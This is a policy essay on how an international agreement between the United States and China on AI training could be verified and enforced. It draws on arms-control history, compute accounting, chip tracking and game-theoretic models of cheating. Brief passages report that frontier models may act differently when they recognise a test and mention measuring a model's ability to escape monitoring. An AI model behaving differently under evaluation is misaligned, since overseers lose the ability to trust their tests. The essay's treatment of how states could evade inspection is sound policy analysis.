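Almost all technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask in *Dual Use Deception* what makes some of it harder to control. To avoid picking a few favourable cases, they examine 24 weapons technologies, which they divide into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, an agreement needs closer monitoring. The other factor is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to learn secrets about other things.

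| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements faced few obstacles | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none | Cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear power shows why the two factors should be considered separately. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so international inspectors have to go inside. Governments tolerate this because an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s satellites served much of the American armed forces and many civilian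 industries. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a complete ban, and that the inspections needed to try might reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to inspect without exposing secrets. Any signs that a system was military would lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Armed forces and companies will also use AI in so many ways that even a limited look at the algorithms might expose other weapons or products. They conclude that agreements to limit military AI face insurmountable obstacles, and suggest limiting what governments do with AI instead of what they possess. Other states could observe a forbidden attack without inspecting any software, but only after the damage had occurred. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, similarly considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons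 that negotiators can count and cap.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence about AI is indirect, though. They left technologies such as electricity off their list because these only improve other weapons, and much military AI does the same.

The testing rule would also cover every large training run, military or civilian, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. They would need to distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one, or from the ordinary work of answering customers' questions. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles to make limits on armies easier to check. That would have damaged their economies far too much. The testing rule would do much less harm because it would delay new models and leave existing ones in use.

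Even so, the rule would do little to protect other secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors checking how much compute a data centre has could learn about its security systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters of chips, in ways that protect trade secrets. Weights would need more protection than anything in the INF factories, because stolen weights would be ready to use, while a spy who learned a missile's dimensions still had to build the missile.

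The United States and China would probably fear different losses from inspection. In a 1951 report, the CIA judged that the United States would learn relatively more from general inspections, because Soviet society was so closed, but that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research. Similarly, American inspectors today might learn more about how China's government and army work, while Chinese inspectors might learn more about frontier models.

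The INF scanner worked because a single measurement distinguished the two missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no comparable way to recognise a harmful system in advance. But the testing rule might only require recognising a large training run, which is probably easier.

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed but argues that limits on superintelligence could survive a worse trade-off. In the model, this could happen if governments feared losing control of their own superintelligence, because they would then expect to gain less from cheating. If *λ* is 0.3 and *G* falls from 18 to 10, the detection needed drops from 83% to 26%. But each government would have to believe the other was equally afraid.

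### A ban without inspections

Governments can also sign an agreement without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses the example of a fermenter to show why inspection would be hard. The same tank may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it is full of valuable commercial secrets.

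The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it by running a huge secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it. They began to grasp the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

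Governments failed to agree on inspections despite the strong case for them. A history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, says the United States passed up the chance to inspect Russian laboratories primarily to protect its own biodefence programme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. War on the Rocks also blames disputes over export controls, which have little to do with the trade-off between inspection and secrecy.

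The theory predicts no agreement when monitoring is too weak and inspections reveal too much, yet more than 180 states have joined the convention. Vaynman and Volpe still count it as support for their theory because the lack of verification left it badly flawed. That is partly fair, but a theory becomes hard to refute if both missing agreements and flawed ones confirm it.

A simpler explanation is that American leaders thought they were giving up little. Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear ones. In the model's terms, American leaders believed *G* was small, so they didn't need much monitoring. Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. An AI agreement without verification would be riskier, since both governments already expect AI to matter a great deal in war.

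### Whether politics matters more than monitoring

Many accounts of the Cold War blame domestic politics for the shortage of arms agreements, especially American hawks who thought no treaty was strict enough. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much cheating would matter. Without the trade-off, negotiators could have satisfied the hawks by agreeing to all the inspections they wanted. This argument accounts well for senators who sincerely worried about cheating, but not for those who opposed any limit on American weapons and demanded impossible inspections because they knew the Soviet Union would refuse.

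*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) gives politics a larger role than Vaynman's earlier work does. It argues that rivals are more likely to reach arms agreements when one side's domestic politics become volatile, for example because of a new leader, a changed cabinet or public unrest. Its data include about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes arms control only slightly more common than war between states.

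Her argument is surprising because political scientists usually associate uncertainty with conflict. If American officials were 90% sure that China would try to cheat on the testing rule, they would probably not bother to negotiate. If a change of leadership in Beijing cut that figure to 50%, they would still have serious doubts, but an agreement with intrusive inspections might be worth trying. Vaynman calls this path "risking". When states that already trust each other become less sure of each other, they take a different path, "hedging", and turn an informal understanding into a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

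Vaynman's book opens with the talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In late 1986, Gorbachev's advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. The following September, Reagan's officials met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over how much verification to demand from Soviet leaders whose intentions they did not know. The two governments signed the treaty three months later.

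Volatility helps explain when rivals are willing to take a chance on an agreement, while the trade-off limits the inspections they can accept when they do. But governments change all the time and arms agreements remain rare, so volatility is clearly not enough to produce one. It can presumably also end agreements, if a new leader dislikes what the last one signed. ISSI's *Nuclear Modernization or Arms Race?* recounts that the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons and allowed on-site inspections, expired in February 2026.

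If Vaynman is right, the best moment for an AI agreement may come with little warning and pass quickly, perhaps after an American election or a change of leader in Beijing. The INF negotiators were ready when their moment came, partly because the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories to find ways to monitor the gates of missile factories in late 1983, just after the first talks collapsed. Sandia's engineers were working on specific designs by 1986, and they built a full-scale site to test them.

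## What could be checked about AI in another country

Inspectors of the testing rule would need several measurements, whereas American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory needed one. Suppose a Chinese developer declares that an approved evaluator tested its latest model in April, and that in May it started a training run with eight times as much compute. American officials would need evidence for five claims before they could believe this.

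| Claim | Why the rule depends on it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China has declared all its large stocks of AI chips | Undeclared chips could carry out an untested run | Sales records, inspections, signals from the chips |
| The new run used about as many operations as declared | The rule applies above five times the last run | Chip counts, running time, power use |
| The other chips were doing other work | A second run could be going on next door | Activity logs, network monitoring, repeated calculations |
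| The model can do what the developer says it can | "Much stronger" may refer to ability as well as compute | Evaluations |
| The evaluator tested that model, and did so before the new run | A report on a different model would prove nothing | Digital fingerprints of the weights, dated records |

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad aims into claims that someone can check. The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Examples would be inspectors, cryptographic proofs and monitoring hardware, respectively.

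*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declarations about the use of compute are true and that the declared uses are within the rules, and they have to confirm that there are no undeclared uses. The second task is harder, because a perfect account of every known data centre does not rule out an unknown one.

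### The view from outside

The United States could estimate the computing power of a Chinese data centre without China's help. From satellite images, Cottier and Bye put the one at Horinger at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. On those assumptions, Horinger would need about 36 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's law on frontier models. But Cottier and Bye's range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so the run could take anywhere from about 20 to 80 days. Even an analyst who knew exactly when a run started and stopped could not estimate to within a factor of three how many operations it performed.

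Satellites are even less help with the third claim, because a data centre training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a government acting alone can see a rival's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in power and compute, but can't reliably find out what the chips are calculating.

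Baker and colleagues count national intelligence, such as spying, as a separate method that could help check every claim in the table and may need no permission from the other side. But its effectiveness is uncertain, and other countries would find its results hard to check. If an American agent inside a Chinese laboratory reported an untested run, publishing the evidence might expose the agent.

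### Finding and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking advanced chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make these chips, while a government could put a data centre in almost any large building. Each side would declare its chips, and foreign inspectors would visit to count them and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately if they let the inspectors in.

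Inspectors could check the declarations against sales records. If Nvidia's records showed 50,000 chips going to a Chinese customer and inspectors found 40,000, China would have to explain the difference. Sales records would be less reliable for Huawei's chips, because the Chinese government could order the company to change them. Inspectors would probably have to count those chips as they left the factory, but Huawei's output is one of the things China would most like to keep secret.

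A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different countries can narrow the area further. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that works similarly. The method reveals only a rough location and doesn't require an inspector inside the building, which eases the trade-off between openness and security. But it depends on keeping the key secret, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better security before governments could rely on the method.

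### Showing what the chips did

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they know the most computation it could have done. They can then ask the developer to account for all of it.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The developer declares that it used 45 million to answer customers and 17 million for small experiments, which leaves 10 million unexplained. At 40% efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, far more than the gap could hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take only 7 million and would fit. An agreement with a lower threshold therefore needs more exact accounts of how chips are used.

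The accounts are of little use if the developer can invent them. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of equipment that could test them. Security features inside the chips could record the chips' activity. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure physical signs such as power use, while a separate group of secure computers repeated some of the calculations to check the declared results.

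The last method checks only a sample. Before anyone chooses the sample, the developer gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the record later. The inspectors then pick some segments at random and rerun them on the secure computers. If 5% of the segments were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The computers would need to handle the developer's code and data without revealing either. Both governments would therefore have to trust the building, the machines and the software, and Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

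Harack and colleagues nevertheless build one of their main proposals around such a site. They propose combining a mutually verified data centre with simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware inside ordinary data centres.

Another option is to limit how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. Chips training one large model exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate freely with one another but give the group only a narrow connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code. The limit may be less useful now than when they wrote. Much of today's training consists of having a model attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts, and generating those attempts looks a lot like answering customers'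 questions.

Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That would be useful for checking a declared test or segment of training. Proving every step of a frontier training run would probably take far too much computing power at present, and a proof about one set of chips cannot show what other chips were doing.

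### Whether an evaluator tested the right model

The testing claim is narrower than the ability claim and easier to check. The evaluator fingerprints the weights at the time of the test, and inspectors later compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the model the developer uses. If the two match and the test report predates the first record of the new run, the developer has kept the rule.

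The evaluator also has to test the weights without being able to copy them. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area that runs only approved code and hides its data from the machine's owner. An American evaluator could send test questions into this area and receive only the scores. According to Scher and Thiergart, simple versions of this should be available soon, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

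Proving what a model can do is both a scientific and a security problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work says that frontier models remain difficult to evaluate, although evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin reports in *Anthropic publishes rare loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models* (2026) that, of four recent models Anthropic compared, the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested.

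Testing the products on sale wouldn't solve this problem either. Jiqizhixin reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index of general ability, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A Chinese official who tested every American model on the market would have missed the stronger internal one.

### People who know

A large training run needs engineers, chip technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal what they know. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as two further methods of verification. Both are relatively simple and have precedents, so governments could introduce them without inventing anything.

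How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, compared with 18% if only 20 people know. A government planning to break the agreement would choose people it trusted, so the real chances might be lower. An engineer who reported an illegal run to foreign inspectors might face prosecution for revealing state secrets, in the United States as well as China. The agreement would have to oblige both governments to protect whistleblowers, and inspectors might need to interview staff without officials in the room.

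Whistleblowers are still the only source in this list who might reveal an intention. An engineer can report that managers ordered the team to prepare a second run, even when cameras show that the chips stayed in their building.

### How soon governments could use these methods

The three main technical studies agree that governments could check much more in a few years than they can now. The table compares their assumptions, which differ.

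| | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | Developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms may improve quickly, and agreements may have to cover secret military uses | A government is determined to hide violations, but the rules cover only work using thousands of chips for months | Leaders strongly want an agreement, and well-funded governments try to cheat |
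| **Main finding** | Inspectors could verify rules on computing in data centres, but detailed rules on AI weapons would remain very hard to check | Six largely independent methods could each support a full check | Physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet |
| **Available first** | Agreements to pool resources or share knowledge of risks | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Inspections and chip counts |
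| **Time for the rest** | A few years of serious effort | Until researchers solve a list of technical problems | Years for most methods, but under two to design and test one device for existing chips |
| **Main costs** | Building and installing monitoring hardware | Developing and testing devices, and perhaps replacing insecure chips | Research, secure hardware and constant tracking of chips |

Harack and colleagues estimate that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They chose pessimistic assumptions so that their methods would still work if conditions turned out badly, but they were optimistic in assuming that governments will make the effort. Even if the United States and China started in 2027, the full system might be ready in 2032, long after the models they were worried about had been released.

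Baker and colleagues warn that until researchers make substantial progress, people could probably get around the methods that use chips and devices. They recommend pilot projects and teams that try to defeat each design. More than a year later, Shih and colleagues wrote that some methods were more mature than others and that practical arrangements would need more research and testing.

Engineers don't know which verification tools to build. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, written by developers of such tools, asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. A sensor that measures total compute would be of little use if negotiators later agreed on a rule about AI systems' abilities.

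METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence of how outside access to an American company works in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Readers had to trust METR's judgement. An American reader might reasonably do so, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American organisation's word on evidence it couldn't see.

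Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would place evaluators from several organisations inside its offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Testing between competitors has been harder to arrange. The two companies tested each other's public models in 2025, and in 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models but did not, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

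In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

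The letter argued that society might need the option to buy time, that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone did not exist. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Its request was modest, since a government could support the research while opposing any limit on its own developers. The letter also shows that some of the people best placed to judge these tools did not think they were ready.

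### Hidden sites, small runs and copied weights

Inspectors can't search a whole country for hidden data centres, so Scher and Thiergart argue that they should concentrate on the chips, without which a data centre can't train anything. This would work better for chips made after the agreement starts than for those already in use. Suppose China had two million H100-equivalents and American estimates could be wrong by 5%. The error would be 100,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Older chips fail and fall behind newer ones, so if inspectors watched all new production, a hidden stock would matter less each year. The first years of an agreement would therefore be the most dangerous, when the verification equipment would also be least ready.

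The risk from small sites is harder to dismiss. Scher and Thiergart mention that developers might combine several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips to carry out one large run. By the same arithmetic, a single group of 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months for 10²⁶ operations but only about two for 10²⁵. Harack and colleagues assume that inspectors will have to cover small data centres too. That is feasible in principle, but it would require many more visits, put many more secrets at risk and give far more companies reason to complain.

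Monitoring training runs also doesn't prevent theft, since someone could copy a model's weights even if inspectors found every chip in order. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights in closely monitored data centres secure enough to stop them leaving. This could work for future models if developers accept the cost, but it wouldn't help with the many capable models whose weights anyone can already download.

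Copying a model mainly exposes a gap in the wording of the testing rule. A developer that started from someone else's model would have no earlier training run of its own for inspectors to use as the baseline. Negotiators could close the gap by counting the compute used to train the original model, though they would need to know how much was used.

### When a strong model needs fewer operations

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave negotiators reason to doubt an assumption behind all the accounting above, that the number of operations is a useful measure of a model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)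 reported. According to Jiqizhixin, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

A fixed compute threshold would gradually stop covering the models it was written for, mainly because algorithms improve. If better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a third of the compute each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁵ in 2028. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would offset about two years of that progress.

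Anthropic has already proposed this for American law. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's law and had recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to ITHome's *Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks objected that it would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A threshold in an international agreement would be harder to revise. Congress can change the threshold in a statute by itself, but the United States would have to bargain with China over every revision unless the agreement included a formula.

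A threshold that rises with each developer's last run, like the one in the testing rule, has the same weakness. Developers first train a model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss, 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

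These figures also count against an alternative from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He suggested that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross them until people understand and monitor AI better. A simple limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Kaplan worries that such limits would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which might make models less safe. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on loss would help, but less than other ways of slowing development.

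Kaplan's disclosure is a serious problem for the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The plan calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the number of operations in each training run and track chips to enforce the limits. It also restricts dangerous research, presumably including work on better algorithms. Restricting that work would address the cause of the problem, but tracking chips would not reveal a new algorithm, which can begin as a few pages of mathematics.

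In *backslashN's Shortform*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the news "really bad" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the strongest might have used more compute, and that the effect depended on how much compute dangerous abilities require. Nesov is right that nobody has shown a dangerous model can be trained on a small, unmonitored cluster. But the amount of compute needed is falling, and a third user reasonably concluded that secret projects would become easier and any pause could not last as long.

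Counting all the compute a developer spends on research would be more reliable than counting the operations in one training run. Kaplan himself says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for the final training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log and classify every use of their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the results. In its example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%.

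They admit that a company determined to mislead the auditor could defeat the basic version. With extra measures, they think the error could fall to about 6%. An error that small is impressive for one company, but on a national scale it leaves room for a violation. If a country had a million H100s, 6% of their work in a month would be enough for a run of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is larger than the runs that produced many of this year's strong models, if Kaplan's figures are typical.

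The classification is also open to dispute, because research to make a model more reliable may make it more capable too. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that definition would discourage safety research and cut off customers' access to AI.

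Anthropic's preferred approach combines several measures: a model's general ability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the company's research AI is doing. This would track the danger more closely than a count of operations, but it would also make an international agreement harder to verify. An inspector can count chips in a data centre but would need a company's internal records to measure AI's share of its research.

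### What a national regulator can do

A national regulator with the right powers could check most of the same claims by ordinary means. It could enter a data centre, demand purchase records, electricity bills and activity logs, and question engineers who would risk punishment for lying. It would not need a building that two rival governments both trusted, because the developer would have to show its code and data to its own country's officials. The regulator would also see confidential evidence of the kind Anthropic removed from METR's published report.

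National policy has the smallest advantage over international agreements in measuring what a model can do. American evaluators have no better methods for testing an American model than a Chinese one, though they can spend longer testing the American model. A national threshold also becomes outdated as fast as an international one. McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, even though the companies involved were within reach of American law.

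Governments could try relying on each other's regulators instead of sending inspectors to every site. China's regulator would collect records from Chinese developers and give the United States a summary, and the American regulator would do the same for China. This would expose fewer secrets, but it would amount to self-reporting by governments. The UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight, and that warning applies at least as strongly to a state whose army wants the next model. American officials would need some independent evidence, such as chip counts or repeats of randomly chosen calculations, to catch false entries in the Chinese regulator's files.

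## How agreements are enforced when no one stands above the parties

Suppose inspectors rerun calculations and find that a Chinese developer has started an untested training run, with approval from officials in Beijing. No court can fine China for this, and no police force can shut down the data centre. Enforcement is whatever makes breaking an agreement worse for the violator than keeping it, and when the agreement is between governments, the other governments have to provide that enforcement themselves.

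In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue that states enforce international law mostly by "outcasting", which means denying lawbreakers the benefits of cooperation and membership instead of using force against them. They think sceptics who conclude that nobody really enforces international law mistake one kind of enforcement for the only kind. They compare international law to the law of medieval Iceland, which had an assembly that judged disputes but no police. A man who defied a judgment could become an outlaw, and other Icelanders carried out the sentence, mainly by refusing to deal with him.

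### Six ways to make a breach costly

When one state breaks an agreement, the injured state can stop keeping its own side. In 1978 an American airline began flying passengers to London and moving them to a smaller plane for Paris. France said this broke the two countries' air agreement and refused to let passengers off a plane in Paris. The United States then ordered French airlines to file all their flight schedules, which partly suspended a benefit of the agreement. Once the governments agreed to arbitration, the United States lifted the order and normal flights resumed.

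A breach can also damage a state's reputation, which makes other states less likely to trust its next promise. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned it. The Soviet government denied for years that it had broken the treaty. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

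Sanctions cut off trade or other dealings that may have nothing to do with the broken rule. To get Libya to cooperate over the bombing of two airliners, the UN Security Council ordered all states in 1992 to cut air links with the country and stop selling it arms. Libya surrendered the suspects for trial seven years later. Hathaway and Shapiro think sanctions by only the countries most directly affected would have put little pressure on Libya.

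Exclusion is narrower because a violator loses only benefits that the agreement itself provides. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its parties trade certain chemicals with one another but not with outsiders, and a party that breaks the rules can lose that right. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending production of these chemicals, the other parties restricted its exports. Foreign donors also paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000.

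A court can make breaking an agreement more damaging for a state even if it has no power to punish. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that a strip of desert Libya occupied belonged to Chad, and Libyan troops left within months. Powerful states find such rulings easier to ignore. The United States rejected the same court's 1986 judgment that US actions against Nicaragua were unlawful, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

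The last resort is force. In 1990 the Security Council authorised states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and a coalition led by the United States did so early the next year.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) enforces its rulings by authorising retaliation. Its panels decide whether a country has broken the trade rules, and if a country that has broken them doesn't change its policy, the WTO can authorise the injured country to raise tariffs up to a fixed amount. In October 2019 it let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year because of subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus. According to the Associated Press (2019), this was the largest of about two dozen such awards in nearly 25 years. The European Union later won a similar right over subsidies to Boeing. Both sides imposed tariffs, then suspended them in 2021 for five years.

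The United States and China could use some of these methods against each other much more easily than others.

| Method | Use against the United States or China |
|---|---|
| Ending one's own compliance | Possible within days, but it restarts the race |
| Loss of reputation | Matters only if the violator wants further agreements |
| Sanctions | Each can veto a UN order, so other countries would join only by choice |
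| Exclusion | Limited to benefits that the other side still provides |
| Court ruling | Requires both to accept a court's authority in advance |
| Force | Risks war between two nuclear powers |

### How long a breach can stay hidden

A government can enforce an agreement just by ending its own compliance when the other cheats, if both expect to deal with each other for a long time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose each government gets 3 per period if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A government that cheats alone gets 5, and the other gets nothing. The discount factor *δ* converts next period's value into today's. It is lower if a government is impatient or expects the agreement to collapse soon for some other reason.

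Each government keeps the agreement until it discovers a breach, and then races for good. Keeping the agreement is therefore worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*)

Suppose it takes *L* periods to discover a breach and respond. A cheater gets 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards, which is worth

[5(1 − *δ*ᴸ) + *δ*ᴸ] / (1 − *δ*)

Neither government gains by cheating if 3 is at least 5 − 4*δ*ᴸ, which we can rearrange as

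*δ*ᴸ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what a cheater gains in each period before discovery, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from cheating successfully and from racing. If *δ* is 0.9, then *δ*⁶ is 0.53 and *δ*⁷ is 0.48, so the agreement holds with a delay of six periods but not seven.

| Payoff for cheating | Payoff for racing | *δ*ᴸ must be at least | Longest safe delay if *δ* is 0.9 |
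|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 11 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 periods |
| 5 | −1 | 0.33 | 10 periods |
| 11 | −1 | 0.67 | 3 periods |

Harsher punishment lets an agreement tolerate undetected cheating for much longer when the gain from cheating is small, but only slightly longer when the gain is large. This is a problem for AI agreements because the gain will probably grow as models improve. If a period is three months, an agreement that could tolerate 18 months of undetected cheating in 2027 might tolerate only six months a few years later under the same terms.

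The delay also includes the time officials take, after inspectors find something odd, to argue over the evidence, choose a response and wait for it to take effect. The United States began its Airbus case in 2004 and won the right to retaliate 15 years later. An AI agreement with a process that slow would be useless against a three-month training run.

### If cheating could win the race for good

So far, the cheater always ends up back in an ordinary race. Suppose instead there is a chance *q* that by the time the other side responds, the cheater has a lead that nobody can ever overcome. It then keeps getting 5 forever. The condition becomes

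*δ*ᴸ(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5

When *δ* is 0.9, the agreement fails once *q* passes about 31% with a delay of three periods, or about 6% with a delay of six. If *q* is above 50%, the agreement fails no matter how quickly inspectors work or how much the governments care about the future. A patient government may even be more tempted to cheat, because it would enjoy its victory for longer.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a more hopeful answer by including the danger of the race itself. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1, and the value of both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe at 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *p* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* the chance that whoever cheats first will win if there is no catastrophe. An agreement is stable if

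*W*(1 − *p*)*w* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a government would cheat only if it had about a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep that chance well below 74%.

They acknowledge that their result depends heavily on the value of winning, which they say could lie between 2 and 10 if governments simply wanted as much territory and as many resources as possible. If it were 4, a government would cheat even with only a 28% chance of victory, so the agreement would fail even if cheating first gave no head start. They also treat losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% in their main example would fall to 61%.

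Whether AI could bring a permanent advantage is much harder to settle than the algebra. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop new weapons and even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A lead in AI could also be self-reinforcing if the leading country's models did most of the work of building better ones.

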